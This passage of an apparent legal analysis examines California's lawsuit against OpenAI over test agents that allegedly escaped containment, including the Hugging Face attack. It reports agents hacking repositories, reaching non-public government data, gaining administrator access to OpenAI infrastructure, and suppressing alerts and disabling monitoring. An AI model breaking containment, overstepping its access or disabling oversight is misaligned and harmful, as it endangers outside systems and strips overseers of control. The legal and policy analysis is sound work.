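Despite the caption, prosecutors could still use a breach of SB 53 to support their Unfair Competition Law claim, because the "unlawful" part of that law lets the state rely on violations of other laws. But they have not presented the suit mainly as a case about a developer that failed to follow its published framework.

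The alleged facts nevertheless resemble evasion. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted the protections it used on released models, tested dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed, and ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. In the complaint's introduction, the state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but does not name those policies there.

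OpenAI can answer that its Preparedness Framework calls for removing refusals in such tests. The state has a stronger case if it can show that OpenAI also removed the monitoring, or kept testing after learning that the containment was failing, because either would contradict an assurance of constant oversight.

Bonta's office said the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 known incidents. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". IBTimes UK pointed out that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, such as an agent reaching a website it was supposed to avoid. The figure makes it hard to treat the Hugging Face breach as an isolated accident, but without the number of tests and a description of each case, it can't show how often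 OpenAI loses control or how much harm resulted.

The state mentions several other cases, including attacks on software repositories and access to non-public data on Australian government websites. In another, agents allegedly gained administrator access to important parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents in internal deployment could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This conduct comes closer to SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident than the Hugging Face breach does, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

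Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. He said that since July the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a way to identify agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

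The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated. The state says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. A judge can settle this more easily than a journalist because a judge can order OpenAI to produce the records.

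### Why use older laws?

Bonta may have chosen his claims as much for their remedies as for the strength of the evidence. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas a court that accepted the state's present claims could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unlawful practices. Such an order could matter much more than a single payment when the conduct is repeated every time a company trains a model.

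The state is also asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, would owe $400,000 between them. But a court might count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties at $1,250 per violation, because the company had sent so many deceptive communications. Counting OpenAI's public assurances in a similar way could lead to far larger penalties than a breach of SB 53 would.

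The Unfair Competition Law also makes fraud easier to prove, because the state has to show only that a business practice is likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended it to. The public nuisance claim is less predictable. OpenAI can argue that tests of dangerous abilities protect the public and that forbidding them would leave everyone less prepared. The state would have to persuade the court that OpenAI could have learned the same things under better containment.

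Other states have turned to general consumer law. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena and an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. A coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The coalition asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show that they were safe. States without an AI safety law can take the same approach.

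Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter the Sunday after he filed the suit, saying OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK reported on the case. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known either, whether for the missing risk tiers or for GPT-5.3-Codex. The law is less than a year old and the attorney general can investigate in private, so the absence of a fine is weak evidence that OpenAI complied. It does mean that nobody yet knows how a court would interpret an ambiguous safety framework, count violations of it, or treat a company that followed a framework with almost nothing in it.

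The investigation has already revealed information that voluntary reporting had not. The state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office about a total of more than 80 incidents, and the lawsuit made that total public. Legal powers can therefore help uncover evasion before any court imposes a penalty, particularly when the evidence is inside the company.

Lawsuits over misleading assurances share a weakness with SB 53, because a developer can reduce its legal risk either by testing more carefully or by saying less about its tests. SB 53 at least prevents complete silence by requiring large developers to publish a framework and report on their models. The nuisance claim would be harder to avoid by promising less, because it depends on the danger a company creates, not on what the company said about it.
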